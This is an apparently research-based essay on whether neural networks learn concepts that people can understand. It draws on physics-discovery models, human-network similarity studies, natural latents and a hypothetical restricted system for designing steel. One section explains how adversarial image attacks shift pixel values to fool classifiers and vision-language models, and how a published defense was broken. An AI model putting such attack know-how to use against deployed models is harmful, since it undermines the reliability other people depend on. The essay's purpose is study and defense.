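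The researchers had narrowed the choice of numbers in both cases. For the pendulum, training rewarded SciNet for keeping its numbers independent of one another. For the planets, the researchers required each number to change at a constant rate. If the orbits are treated as circles, Earth's angle around the Sun grows steadily by 360 degrees a year and Mars's by about 191, so both qualify. But their sum also grows steadily, by about 551 degrees a year, and their difference by about 169, so these qualify too. SciNet could have used either pair, or countless others, and it learned mixtures of the two angles. The same problem arose in the first section, where a learner might describe a gear by any weighted sum of its speed and temperature.

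Li, Gu and Wu (2024) extended SciNet in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* by having a network learn the variables and the equations together. They report that it found the correct theories for planetary motion, Newtonian gravity and two cases from quantum mechanics.

### The right number of unfamiliar variables

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues gave a network much less help. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), a lava lamp and a flame. The network had to predict the next two frames of video from the previous two. It first compressed each pair of frames, with 49,152 numbers per frame, into a much shorter list.

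They then estimated how many independent variables these lists contained by counting how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance. Doubling the search distance finds about twice as many points on a line, about four times as many on a surface, and so on. The estimate for the double pendulum was four, which is correct because each of its two arms has an angle and a speed. The estimate for an elastic double pendulum was six, which is also correct. They then trained another network to compress the lists into that number of variables.

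The counts are a little less impressive than they seem. Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and speeds come in pairs, so anything between three and five became four. This rule relies on human knowledge of physics, and it doesn't always hold. A later study, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), includes fluid flow behind a cylinder, which needs three variables.

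The variables contained much of the same information as angles and speeds, though they were not those quantities. Chen and colleagues recovered the conventional quantities by training a small network on examples with known values. For the double pendulum, the recovered angles were off by about 10 degrees on average. Chen and colleagues left translating the variables into physics that people can interpret to future work.

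Later studies have produced more orderly variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* found that the variables jump about without extra constraints, and that requiring them to change smoothly gives much more orderly paths. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) kept only the information in a video that helps predict what comes next. For a real pendulum, this method recovered both the number of variables and the shape of the space of possible states. This is encouraging, though the researchers could recognize the shape because physicists already knew how pendulums move.

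### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them. Kepler could predict the paths of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict the next position of each planet. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using only 1 percent of the true forces as examples. If the network had been using something like Newton's law, it should have learned this easily, but the forces it predicted were inaccurate.

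They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and speeds, the same procedure found the correct law every time.

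Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. When reconstructing the board after a series of moves, they often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. They had learned to predict legal moves, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards that have the same legal moves. AlphaZero had to win its games, which probably requires representing much more about the board.

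In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found part of the reason for the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never learned this well, so it couldn't accurately measure the distances that the law of gravity depends on.

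Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. The figures show how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Size and shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
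| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks given two positions calculated something very close to Newton's force, while those given a hundred fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. The latter predicted more accurately because a long record averages out the noise. So the same physics and nearly the same network produced different variables, and pressure for accuracy favored the ones that explain less. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian networks would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. They also simplified the problem by giving every sun the same mass. They knew to limit the network to two positions because they already knew Newton's laws, and researchers looking for an undiscovered law wouldn't have that guidance.

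### The same information under different labels

Good predictions and the right number of variables therefore don't determine which variables a network will use. This is compatible with the theorem on natural latents, under which two natural latents over the same parts must be functions of each other but can differ by any relabeling that keeps the information.

A single orbit shows how much freedom that leaves. Suppose planets all travel in one plane and in the same direction around a sun of known mass. Four numbers determine a planet's entire path, two for its position at some moment and two for its velocity. Four other numbers also determine it: the length of the ellipse, how stretched it is, which way it points, and how far along it the planet is at that moment. If perfect observations of the planet are divided into an early stretch and a late one, an observer can calculate either set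 of numbers from either stretch. Once the observer has the numbers, neither stretch adds any information about the other. Both sets are therefore exact natural latents, and astronomers routinely convert between them.

Newton's law is not in either set. It is the same for every orbit in the data, so it carries zero bits of information, and the theorem gives no reason to expect Vafa's network to represent it. Researchers could change this by simulating worlds in which gravity weakens with distance at different rates. Each stretch of an orbit would then be evidence about the rate, and a network would have to infer the rate to predict well.

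The theorem doesn't even determine the number of variables. You can pack two numbers into one without losing information by alternating their digits, so that 0.27 and 0.94 become 0.2974. Networks are unlikely to do this, since they tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, and with digit packing a small change in an input can make the result jump. Chen and colleagues relied on this smoothness, as well as on the physics, when they found four variables for the double pendulum.

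This freedom would be a practical problem for a restricted system. A steel model might compress everything relevant about a sample into two numbers, each a mix of grain size and carbon content. A metallurgist would have all the relevant information but not know what either number meant. With enough samples of known grain size and carbon content, they could work out the conversion, much as Chen and colleagues recovered the angles. But this works only for quantities that people can already measure, so it won't identify a new one.

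A better remedy may be to look for natural latents over narrower parts of the system. Suppose two cameras both film only the upper arm of a double pendulum. Their pictures share only the angle of that arm, so that angle alone is the natural latent over the two pictures. A network could still record it on an unusual scale, but a person can learn a new scale for one quantity far more easily than separate four mixed quantities. Developers of a steel model could similarly compare pairs of instruments that respond to grain size and little else. Condensation does something related by giving each group of observations its own latent. Nobody seems to have tried this on the double pendulum, where it would be an easy way to test whether the theory can pick out the variables that physicists use.

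### Looking for familiar concepts

All these studies share a selection effect, because researchers look for concepts they already have and can recognize success only when they find one of them. McGrath and colleagues listed their chess concepts before they ran their probes. A reader writing in the forum post *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* found the results encouraging but worried that the method would be hard to extend to subjects whose concepts nobody can write down as exact rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in physics, since designing a probe for force requires already knowing about force.

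Suppose a network relies on 1,000 concepts, and people have 100 of them. If researchers probe for 120 human concepts and find those 100, they have found 83 percent of what they looked for. But if the network uses all its concepts equally often, only one in ten of the concepts in its output will be familiar to its readers. The studies of chess and DNA mostly measure the share of human concepts that appear in the network, while the usefulness of a restricted system depends more on the share of the network's concepts that people recognize. Simon and Zou report both for proteins, finding up to a third of the known concepts in a single layer and labels for less than a fifth of the features.

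Some methods select for human concepts when describing what a network has learned. *ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations while training the autoencoder, so that its features line up better with known biology. This is useful to biologists, but it means the features are no longer independent evidence that the protein model arrived at the same concepts as people.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) argue that in much of the earlier work, researchers tried to fit everything a machine knows into what people also know. To avoid this, they searched AlphaZero for concepts missing from human games and then taught some of them to grandmasters.

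A fairer estimate would start with a random sample of features. *Chessformer* comes close to this by showing the first 20 features from each layer, in an arbitrary order, instead of the most impressive ones. Researchers could also sample features in proportion to how much the network's predictions depend on them. Experts would describe each feature from some examples, then use the description to predict where the feature will be active in new ones. Including features from an untrained network, without telling the experts, would show how often people see a familiar concept where the network has learned none.

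## How deep does the agreement between networks and people go?

Networks trained on photographs and text are the most likely to share people's concepts, because people supplied their data and often their categories. If these networks still organize the world differently from people, there is less reason to expect a restricted system to share people's concepts.

### Picking the odd one out

Researchers often compare people and networks with a simple task in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes an early version of the best-known dataset, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both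 drinks. The dataset has grown to 4.7 million human answers about 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion sets of three.

To get a network's answer, researchers find the two pictures whose representations in the network are most similar and take the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time. The best possible predictor would match only about 67 percent of the time, because people often disagree with one another.

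*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger image classifiers named objects more accurately but didn't consistently make more humanlike choices. Fitting a linear transformation of a network's representation to some of the human answers helped much more, substantially raising agreement on new images and on two other sets of human judgments. The transformation can stretch some attributes and shrink others, but it can't add information, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how much weight each attribute gets, as with the five pictures that two networks arranged differently.

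In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected human answers to three kinds of trial. Some compared objects from very different categories, some compared objects within one category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. They scored each network by how often it matched the most common human answer, then fine-tuned the networks on simulated human judgments and scored them again.

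| Kind of trial | Networks before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Before fine-tuning, many networks were about as good as people at category boundaries but much worse at judging which categories belong together. A classifier trained on labeled photographs had the lowest score, 36 percent, which is barely better than guessing. Its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, color or background.

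The best network on these broad trials, DINOv2, learned from photographs without labels. The lack of labels may have helped, because a classifier's training usually treats every wrong label as equally wrong and so gives no direct information about whether a lizard is more like a fish or a fern. The result is mildly encouraging for a restricted system, which would also have no human labels, although people took and selected DINOv2's photographs.

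Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on details. The comparison with people suggests that agreement is strongest for ordinary categories, such as dogs and cars, and weaker for both finer distinctions and the larger groups those categories belong to. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision networks, or slightly better.

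Fine-tuning on human judgments also improved the networks' performance in 32 of 40 tests in which they had to recognize categories from a single example of each. This suggests that the human arrangement captures something about the world that the networks had missed, although people also chose the categories in the tests. A restricted system couldn't be fine-tuned this way, because a network that learns to imitate human judgments is learning a model of humans.

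### The same choice for different reasons

A network can choose the same odd one out as a person for a different reason. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the reasons behind the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They used 20 million of the network's choices to find 70 dimensions, which are properties that an object can have to a greater or lesser degree. They did the same with the human choices and found 68.

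Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, such as whether something is food or technology. The network's dimensions were more often about appearance, such as roundness or greenness, or mixed appearance with meaning. Other image networks had the same visual bias, but it was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text.

The network's similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55, and correlations between the best-matched dimensions reached 0.80. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, and many of the pictures that scored highly on it showed animals, but Mahner and colleagues found that cages and wire mesh also scored highly and some animals scored very low. In a sizable fraction of trials, the network and people made the same choice based on different dimensions.

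The researchers had first checked the dimensions with two standard methods for interpreting networks. They highlighted the parts of a picture that affected a dimension, and they generated new pictures that scored as highly as possible on it. Both methods seemed to confirm the labels people had given the dimensions, and the researchers found the mismatch only when they compared the dimensions directly with human ones. A metallurgist could make the same mistake by looking only at the clearest examples of each feature when naming the features of a network trained on steel data.

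Language models seem to have the opposite bias. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5, using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using pictures. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, as people do. But dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things appeared only in the human choices. The models also had separate dimensions for narrower groups, such as vegetables and headwear.

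Despite these differences, the models grouped objects sensibly. Du and colleagues used the dimensions to sort objects into 18 categories. They were right 83 percent of the time with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78 percent with Gemini's and 87 percent with people's. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found a similar gap. Models trained only on text matched the ratings much better on features that don't depend on the senses or movement. These models capture too little about appearance, whereas classifiers trained on pixels rely on it too much. A restricted system's concepts would probably be biased in the same way toward whatever its instruments measure.

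Newer models do better than GPT-3.5 and VGG-16. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, published in June 2026, reports that similarity ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed closely, though not perfectly, with human ratings. The models had trouble reproducing the differences between individual people. They had also learned from enormous amounts of human text, so their success is only weak evidence of what a system without that text would do.

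### Comparisons with the brain

Some researchers compare networks with brain activity instead of with people's answers. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. In 22 of them, researchers gave a network and a person the same material, then trained a linear map to predict the person's brain activity from the network's representations. Predictions were usually better for larger and more capable language models.

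That trend may partly reflect the width of the networks. One of the studies controlled for width by comparing trained networks with untrained ones of the same width, and the advantage of larger networks then shrank or even reversed. A match between a brain and a language model can also have a simpler cause than a shared concept. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* reports that brain responses to pictures resemble language models' representations of the captions, but acknowledges that the viewers may have been silently captioning the pictures.

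*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, November 2026) tested for convergence among networks trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The study compared 14 networks from five families with different designs and training data. The networks processed recordings of six people who had watched the same 180 minutes of *The Big Bang Theory*, a television comedy.

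Waehner and colleagues measured how well simple predictors could recover standard features of the EEG signal, such as its power in different frequency bands, from each network's representations. Within a family, networks that did better on this measure were more similar to networks in other families, by both neighbor overlap and CKA, the score that depends on distances. The number of weights in a network did not reliably predict either score.

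Calibrating the scores in the usual way, by shuffling the moments, would have exaggerated the agreement. Brain activity and television scenes both change gradually, so almost any network will represent nearby moments similarly. Shuffling removes this similarity from the comparison scores, which makes the real scores look too impressive. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one recording in time relative to the other, which preserved the gradual changes but broke the match in content. The neighbor overlap between one family of EEG networks and a vision model grew with the size of the EEG network, but it grew about as fast when the recordings were misaligned.

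The better EEG networks also had higher CKA scores with language models that read captions of the same scenes. The trend was weaker and less consistent for vision models, and neighbor overlap showed no consistent trend for either. This is almost the reverse of the EPFL result for pictures and captions, where neighbor overlap remained after calibration and the trend in CKA mostly disappeared. Waehner and colleagues suggest that sensory details might determine which moments are neighbors in the EEG networks, while the overall arrangement reflects meaning, but they didn't test this.

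The study used only six viewers and one television series. It is decent evidence that networks trained on brain signals converge with one another, but it didn't test whether those networks use the same concepts as the people whose brains produced the signals.

### An apple that becomes a toaster

All these comparisons used ordinary material rather than adversarial images, which are slightly altered pictures that classifiers get wildly wrong. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a picture in which a person sees an apple with some barely visible noise, while a network confidently classifies it as a toaster.

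A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. Under a common rule, an attacker may change each number by at most 8. An attacker with access to the network can calculate whether raising or lowering each number would increase the score for "toaster", then shift every number in the direction that does. Each shift has a tiny effect on the score, but the effects of all 3,072 add up.

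If the score were a sum in which every number counted equally, 3,072 shifts that all pushed it the same way would change it about 55 times as much as 3,072 random shifts typically would, because random shifts mostly cancel out. So a network can handle ordinary noise very well and still fail under attack.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attributes adversarial examples to a subtle mismatch between how people classify pictures and what a network learns from their labels. The two agree on most pictures, but an attacker can search for the ones on which they disagree most. On this account, the network's concept of an apple always differed slightly from the human one, but ordinary pictures didn't show the difference. The network treats some patterns that look like noise to people as evidence of a toaster.

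Images that fool one network also fool others surprisingly often, though they don't affect people comparably. Networks have evidently converged on some patterns that people don't use. This is a concrete example of how machines could share concepts that no person has.

But the network may still have the human concept. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan altered a picture of a dog so that the network labeled it a car, the middle layers still represented it mostly as a dog. However, they could also fool the middle layers by targeting them directly, so no single layer's version of the concept was safe from attack.

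Newer models still have the weakness. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks that change what vision-language models perceive in an image by altering each pixel value by no more than 4 out of 255. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes adversarial images that work on many of the most advanced models, even when the attacker has no access to their internals.

### A defense that mostly failed

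Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make a network's concepts more like people's. People recognize a cat from many distances and while their eyes make constant small movements, whereas most classifiers learn from single, sharp images. They therefore gave their classifier four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, and added noise and small random shifts. They also combined the predictions of several layers, using a rule that kept any one layer from dominating.

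In tests, this classifier still gave the right answer for about 72 percent of attacked pictures from a standard set with 10 categories, and 48 percent from a harder set with 100. The changes that fooled it often made sense to people. For example, an attack that turned an elephant into a dinosaur colored it green and added spikes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses this result to support its claim that humanlike visual concepts depend partly on architecture.

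Most of the robustness disappeared under a stronger attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the publicly released code. Under the kind of attack used in the original tests, it correctly classified 62 percent of pictures from the easier set and 48 percent from the harder one. Under the stronger attack they designed, with the same limit on the size of the changes, the figures fell to 11 and 14 percent.

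The original attack had failed because the defense made it hard to calculate which changes would help. The random noise and the rule for combining layers caused the scores to jump about, so the attack couldn't find a good direction. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, averaged the calculations over many random versions of the noise, and found adversarial images for this simpler classifier. Those images usually fooled the original one too. (The first version of their report had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and these figures come from the corrected version.)

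Some of the successful changes made sense to a person, including one that turned a cat into a dog, while others looked like noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable changes are not a reliable sign of robustness. Architecture may well affect how humanlike a network's concepts look, but this architecture didn't produce concepts that stay humanlike under such changes.

Adversarial training has a better record. Developers attack the network during training and add the attacked pictures to its data with the correct labels. The best such methods that Fort and Lakshminarayanan listed in 2024 reached about 74 percent accuracy on the easier set and 43 percent on the harder one. People have to supply the correct labels for pictures, but a laboratory could supply them for steel by making an alloy and testing it. A restricted system could therefore use adversarial training without learning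 about people, though every correction would require a physical experiment.

### Why a search for good designs has the same effect

A restricted system might never meet an attacker, but its own search can exploit errors in its concepts as an attacker would. A system that searches millions of alloy recipes for the toughest one favors any recipe with a high toughness score, including those it scores too high by mistake. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that pictures also stop looking right to people when someone is only trying to maximize how apple-like a network rates them.

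The damage from the search depends on the kind of errors in the score. Suppose a recipe's score is its real toughness plus a random error. Both follow bell curves, and the errors are typically half as large as the differences in toughness. If the system picks the recipe with the best score out of a million, real toughness will on average account for four-fifths of that recipe's lead in score over a typical one. The score will overstate the recipe's toughness, but the recipe will still be very tough.

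Suppose instead that the score is almost perfect, except that one recipe in 100,000 gets a very high score it doesn't deserve. Engineers who checked 100 random recipes would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including one of these. But a million recipes would contain about ten of them, and the system would recommend one. This score would look better than the first in any ordinary test but would be far worse to search with. Adversarial images suggest that networks can have errors like these, which are very rare in ordinary data but easy to find by searching.

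Developers could use a second, separately trained network to check the first network's recommendations for these errors. This would catch errors peculiar to the first network, but some others would probably pass the check, because adversarial images that fool one network often fool another. The materials models that failed in similar ways on unfamiliar molecules are another reason not to assume that two networks' errors are independent.

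### How much people agree with one another

People's concepts also differ, so perfect agreement would be an unreasonable standard for a machine. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, then answered them again. People gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

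Marti and colleagues then grouped people whose answers were similar, allowing for this inconsistency. They estimated that the concept behind even a common noun has at least ten to thirty measurably different versions in the population. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a version ranged from about 14 to 70 percent for the animals and from 13 to 33 percent for the politicians. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences, and tended to expect about two-thirds of other people to agree with them even when hardly anyone did.

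The paper also puts agreement between different people at 50 percent on average, and as low as 33 percent for some concepts. These figures can't be simple shares of matching answers, because with only two possible answers, the average share of matches among many people can't fall much below half, however divided they are. The groups are therefore better evidence of how much people differ.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

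These differences are mostly about what an animal resembles or what traits it has, and they rarely prevent people from talking about it. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can still point to the same penguin. *Avoiding Conflict* argues more generally that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts. People do sometimes disagree about what a word applies to, but mainly in unusual cases. In 1973, the linguist William Labov found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places and disagree most about atypical examples.

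By this standard, the networks' differences from people in the odd-one-out task look fairly ordinary. The best network in the broad trials matched the usual human answer 57 percent of the time without fine-tuning, compared with 62 percent agreement among people. But almost everyone who looked at the altered picture of the apple would call it an apple, so a network that labels it a toaster is far outside the range of human disagreement.

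### How much agreement would be enough

A restricted system doesn't need to judge similarity as its readers do. Two metallurgists can disagree about whether a steel is more like cast iron or titanium and still read the same data sheet correctly. An engineer needs the system's label "tough" to be right about as often as a competent colleague's. Technical subjects have an advantage here because a standard test can settle whether a steel is tough, which no test can do for a description like "a graceful seal."

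The label also has to be right for the recipes the system recommends, since a search may favor recipes for which the label is wrong. Engineers could choose 59 recommendations at random, make the alloys and test them. If all 59 were tough, the engineers could be 95 percent confident that the label was right for at least 95 percent of the system's recommendations.

That would probably be enough for deciding which alloys to study next. For a bridge, engineers might want at most one wrong label in 1,000, and they would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be equally confident. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the system began to search harder, because its new recommendations might come from a region where its concept of toughness no longer matched theirs.

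## Is a shared concept enough to make an output intelligible?

Metallurgists might be unable to use the output of a restricted system that studies steel, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the system has formed the same concepts they have. Similarly, a person who knows every word in a long contract may not be able to tell what it commits them to.

### A definition that leaves people out

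An output is intelligible when a person competent in the subject can understand it and use it to predict, check or act. A restricted system can't apply this test to its own output, because it has no information about such people. The theory of natural latents suggests a test it could apply instead, which counts an output as intelligible if every quantity in it is at least approximately a natural latent of the subject. The translation theorem implies that readers who make the same predictions about the subject as the system, and can fully explain them, already have the information in each of these quantities.

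Suppose a materials system has found a way to toughen a one-kilogram steel bar by heating and cooling it. The system could give the furnace schedule as a series of atomic positions. The bar contains about 10^25 atoms and each needs three coordinates, so a single moment of the schedule would take about 3 × 10^25 numbers. Or the system could give temperatures and times: heat the bar to 850°C, hold it there for 30 minutes, cool it in oil, then reheat it to 200°C for two hours.

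The atomic version contains all the information in the short one. Positions at two nearby moments give the speeds of the atoms, and a large enough computer could calculate the temperature from those. But no metallurgist could read it, and the definition correctly excludes it because the position of one atom isn't redundant. Nobody could work it out from the other end of the bar. The temperature during the hold qualifies for the same reasons as the temperature of a gas. The time qualifies too, because any two clocks in the plant show nearly the same time.

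Wentworth and Lorell describe another kind of natural latent, between a system's earlier and later states. Some systems, left alone for long enough, keep one part of their state almost unchanged while the rest becomes effectively random. The part that lasts is an approximate latent of this kind. In a finished steel bar, the vibrations of the atoms lose their earlier pattern in a tiny fraction of a second, while the grains stay the same size for years. A description of the bar that an engineer will use next month should therefore include the grain size and leave out the vibrations.

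The cooling step is harder to describe because the surface of the bar cools faster than the center, so the bar briefly has no single temperature. The system would have to divide the bar into thin layers and give a temperature for each, or describe the oil, which has one temperature if somebody keeps stirring it. The definition therefore works only if the output also identifies the parts that each latent describes.

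### Matching latents to words

The short schedule uses English words and the Celsius scale, and the definition supplies neither. Without them, the system might describe the hold as "latent 412 at 0.63". Wentworth and Lorell concede that agents who communicate through natural latents still have to do "the hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world.

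For temperature, the developers can do this work with a thermometer. They find which of the system's latents tracks the thermometer's readings and record the conversion in a table outside the network. The table is used to turn "latent 412 at 0.63" into "850°C" just before the output reaches a reader. The system never receives the label, so labeling gives it no information about people.

Finding the right latent may not take many measurements. Suppose the system has 1,000 wrong candidate latents as well as the right one, and each candidate divides steel samples into high and low in a way unrelated to the others. Each labeled sample rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. About one wrong candidate is left after 10 samples, and after 20 there is about one chance in 1,000 that any are left. If the latents form a continuum, the samples narrow the range but never identify one latent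 exactly.

Even with perfect measurements, some words and latents would have no counterpart. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues that people built up their vocabularies together over time, so words don't simply follow nature's own divisions. Its example is number words, which few people, if any, could invent but nearly everyone learns easily. People who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count.

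Developers can coin a word for a natural latent that lacks one, and the example of numbers suggests that people can learn a concept from others much more easily than they could invent it. If a useful word has no natural latent behind it, as may be true of "three", developers can build it into the output format. For example, they can give a schedule a field for the number of times to repeat a step, without teaching the system anything about its readers.

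### Plans too long to follow

A schedule could also change the temperature every second for three hours. Each of its 10,800 temperatures would be a natural latent with a familiar name, and an automatic furnace could follow the schedule exactly. But a metallurgist who read it couldn't tell what most of the changes were for, or notice if one was a mistake. The definition applies to each quantity separately, so it doesn't limit how many a schedule can contain.

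The developers' simplest remedy is to ask for the best schedule with at most six steps. The system can count steps without knowing why the limit exists. It does learn something about people from the limit, but not much, since a choice among 64 possible limits conveys at most six bits. The developers can also see how much toughness they lose by imposing the limit. If the best short schedule gives 97 percent of the toughness of the best long one, they will probably take the short one. If it gives only 60 percent, the long schedule must rely on something that can't be expressed in six steps, and they might look for a new concept that would shorten it.

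The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues note in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) that people rarely plan more than a few moves ahead because the possible combinations multiply quickly. If a schedule has six settings with ten possible values each, and every setting affects the best value of the others, a reader must consider a million combinations to check that the schedule is the best. If the settings don't affect one another, there are only 60 values to check. A system can measure whether the settings interact from the steel alone, by changing one setting and seeing whether the best values of the others change. It could then favor plans whose parts a reader can check separately.

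### Choosing what to report

A hot steel bar has many natural latents, such as the temperature, carbon content, density and electrical resistance that its two halves share. A furnace operator needs only a few of these, and a researcher who wants to know why the bar cracked may need different ones. A system that reported all of them would satisfy the definition but overwhelm its readers with true statements they don't need.

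Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a good explainer needs a model of its listener. They want language models to help people understand how the models work through conversation, by keeping track of what each person knows and where that person is confused. They imagine a model that tries hard to explain itself but has no information about the user. They think it might succeed with simple concepts but would depend on "luck or verbosity" for complex ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends that an AI scientist keep a model of the background knowledge of whoever it is teaching, since different scientists may need different explanations.

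However, a fact's relevance depends partly on the task, which a restricted system can model. It can vary each quantity in a simulation and report the ones that most affect toughness. If an error of 20 degrees in the hold temperature ruins the bar but the room's humidity makes no difference, the schedule should include the temperature and omit the humidity, whoever reads it.

The remaining question is what a particular reader already knows, which the reader can judge better than the system can. The developers could arrange the output like a reference book, with the broadest facts first and the details after them, and let readers look up what they need. This is less efficient than learning from a good tutor. Kim and colleagues compare it to using a chatbot without a memory, whose users must keep reminding it that they don't know string theory. An engineer who receives a few alloy recipes a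 year could probably tolerate that. If readers can ask the system questions, the developers would also have to prevent it from learning from them, because the questions reveal what readers find hard.

Kim and colleagues accept that their approach has risks because a language model's picture of its user can change its behavior in subtle and unwanted ways. They think methods that inspect a network's internals may be better for high-stakes uses or for models that might deceive people. Researchers originally proposed systems without human models for those same conditions. A fixed report also lets all the reviewers read the same text and compare notes. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model could write a summary at the end of each conversation, but every reviewer would still have had a different conversation.

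A model of the listener doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which people tried to learn a strategy for choosing the most informative examples. They trained on electrical circuits, then tried related problems in two other subjects. Some learned on their own, some read explanations written and scored by language models, and some read short explanations by experts. The machine-written explanations weren't good enough to teach the strategy, although language models learn a great deal about people from human text.

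### Finding concepts that people lack

The hardest case for the definition is a natural latent that nobody has learned yet. The translation theorem doesn't cover this case if the system predicts better than its readers do, and people can't use an instrument like a thermometer to identify a quantity they have never measured.

Such concepts may be common in systems that outperform people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a grandmaster-level chess network with 270 million weights. They detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

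The best evidence that people can learn a machine's new concepts comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its network and taught them to four of the world's best players.

For any position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in one of the network's layers, defined by a set of weights like those of a linear probe. They looked for weights that scored the selected line higher than the rejected ones at every move. Of the sets that worked, they chose the one with the smallest weights in total, which leaves most of the weights at zero.

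Suppose a layer has only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) after the preferred move and (2, 3, 4) after the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) score the preferred move higher, 5 to 3. But the weights (0, 0, −1) also score it higher, −1 to −4, so a single comparison doesn't determine what the concept is. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice by adding rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They also searched for concepts that a plan avoids, by requiring the preferred line to have the lower score.

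The researchers focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lacked. In one, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The boards themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so the extra directions probably came from how the network represented the boards. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two of its more advanced versions disagreed about the best move.

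### Filtering for concepts worth teaching

Many of the directions Schut and colleagues found were useless or already familiar to chess players. To filter them, the team tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier copy of AlphaZero. They chose a copy that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

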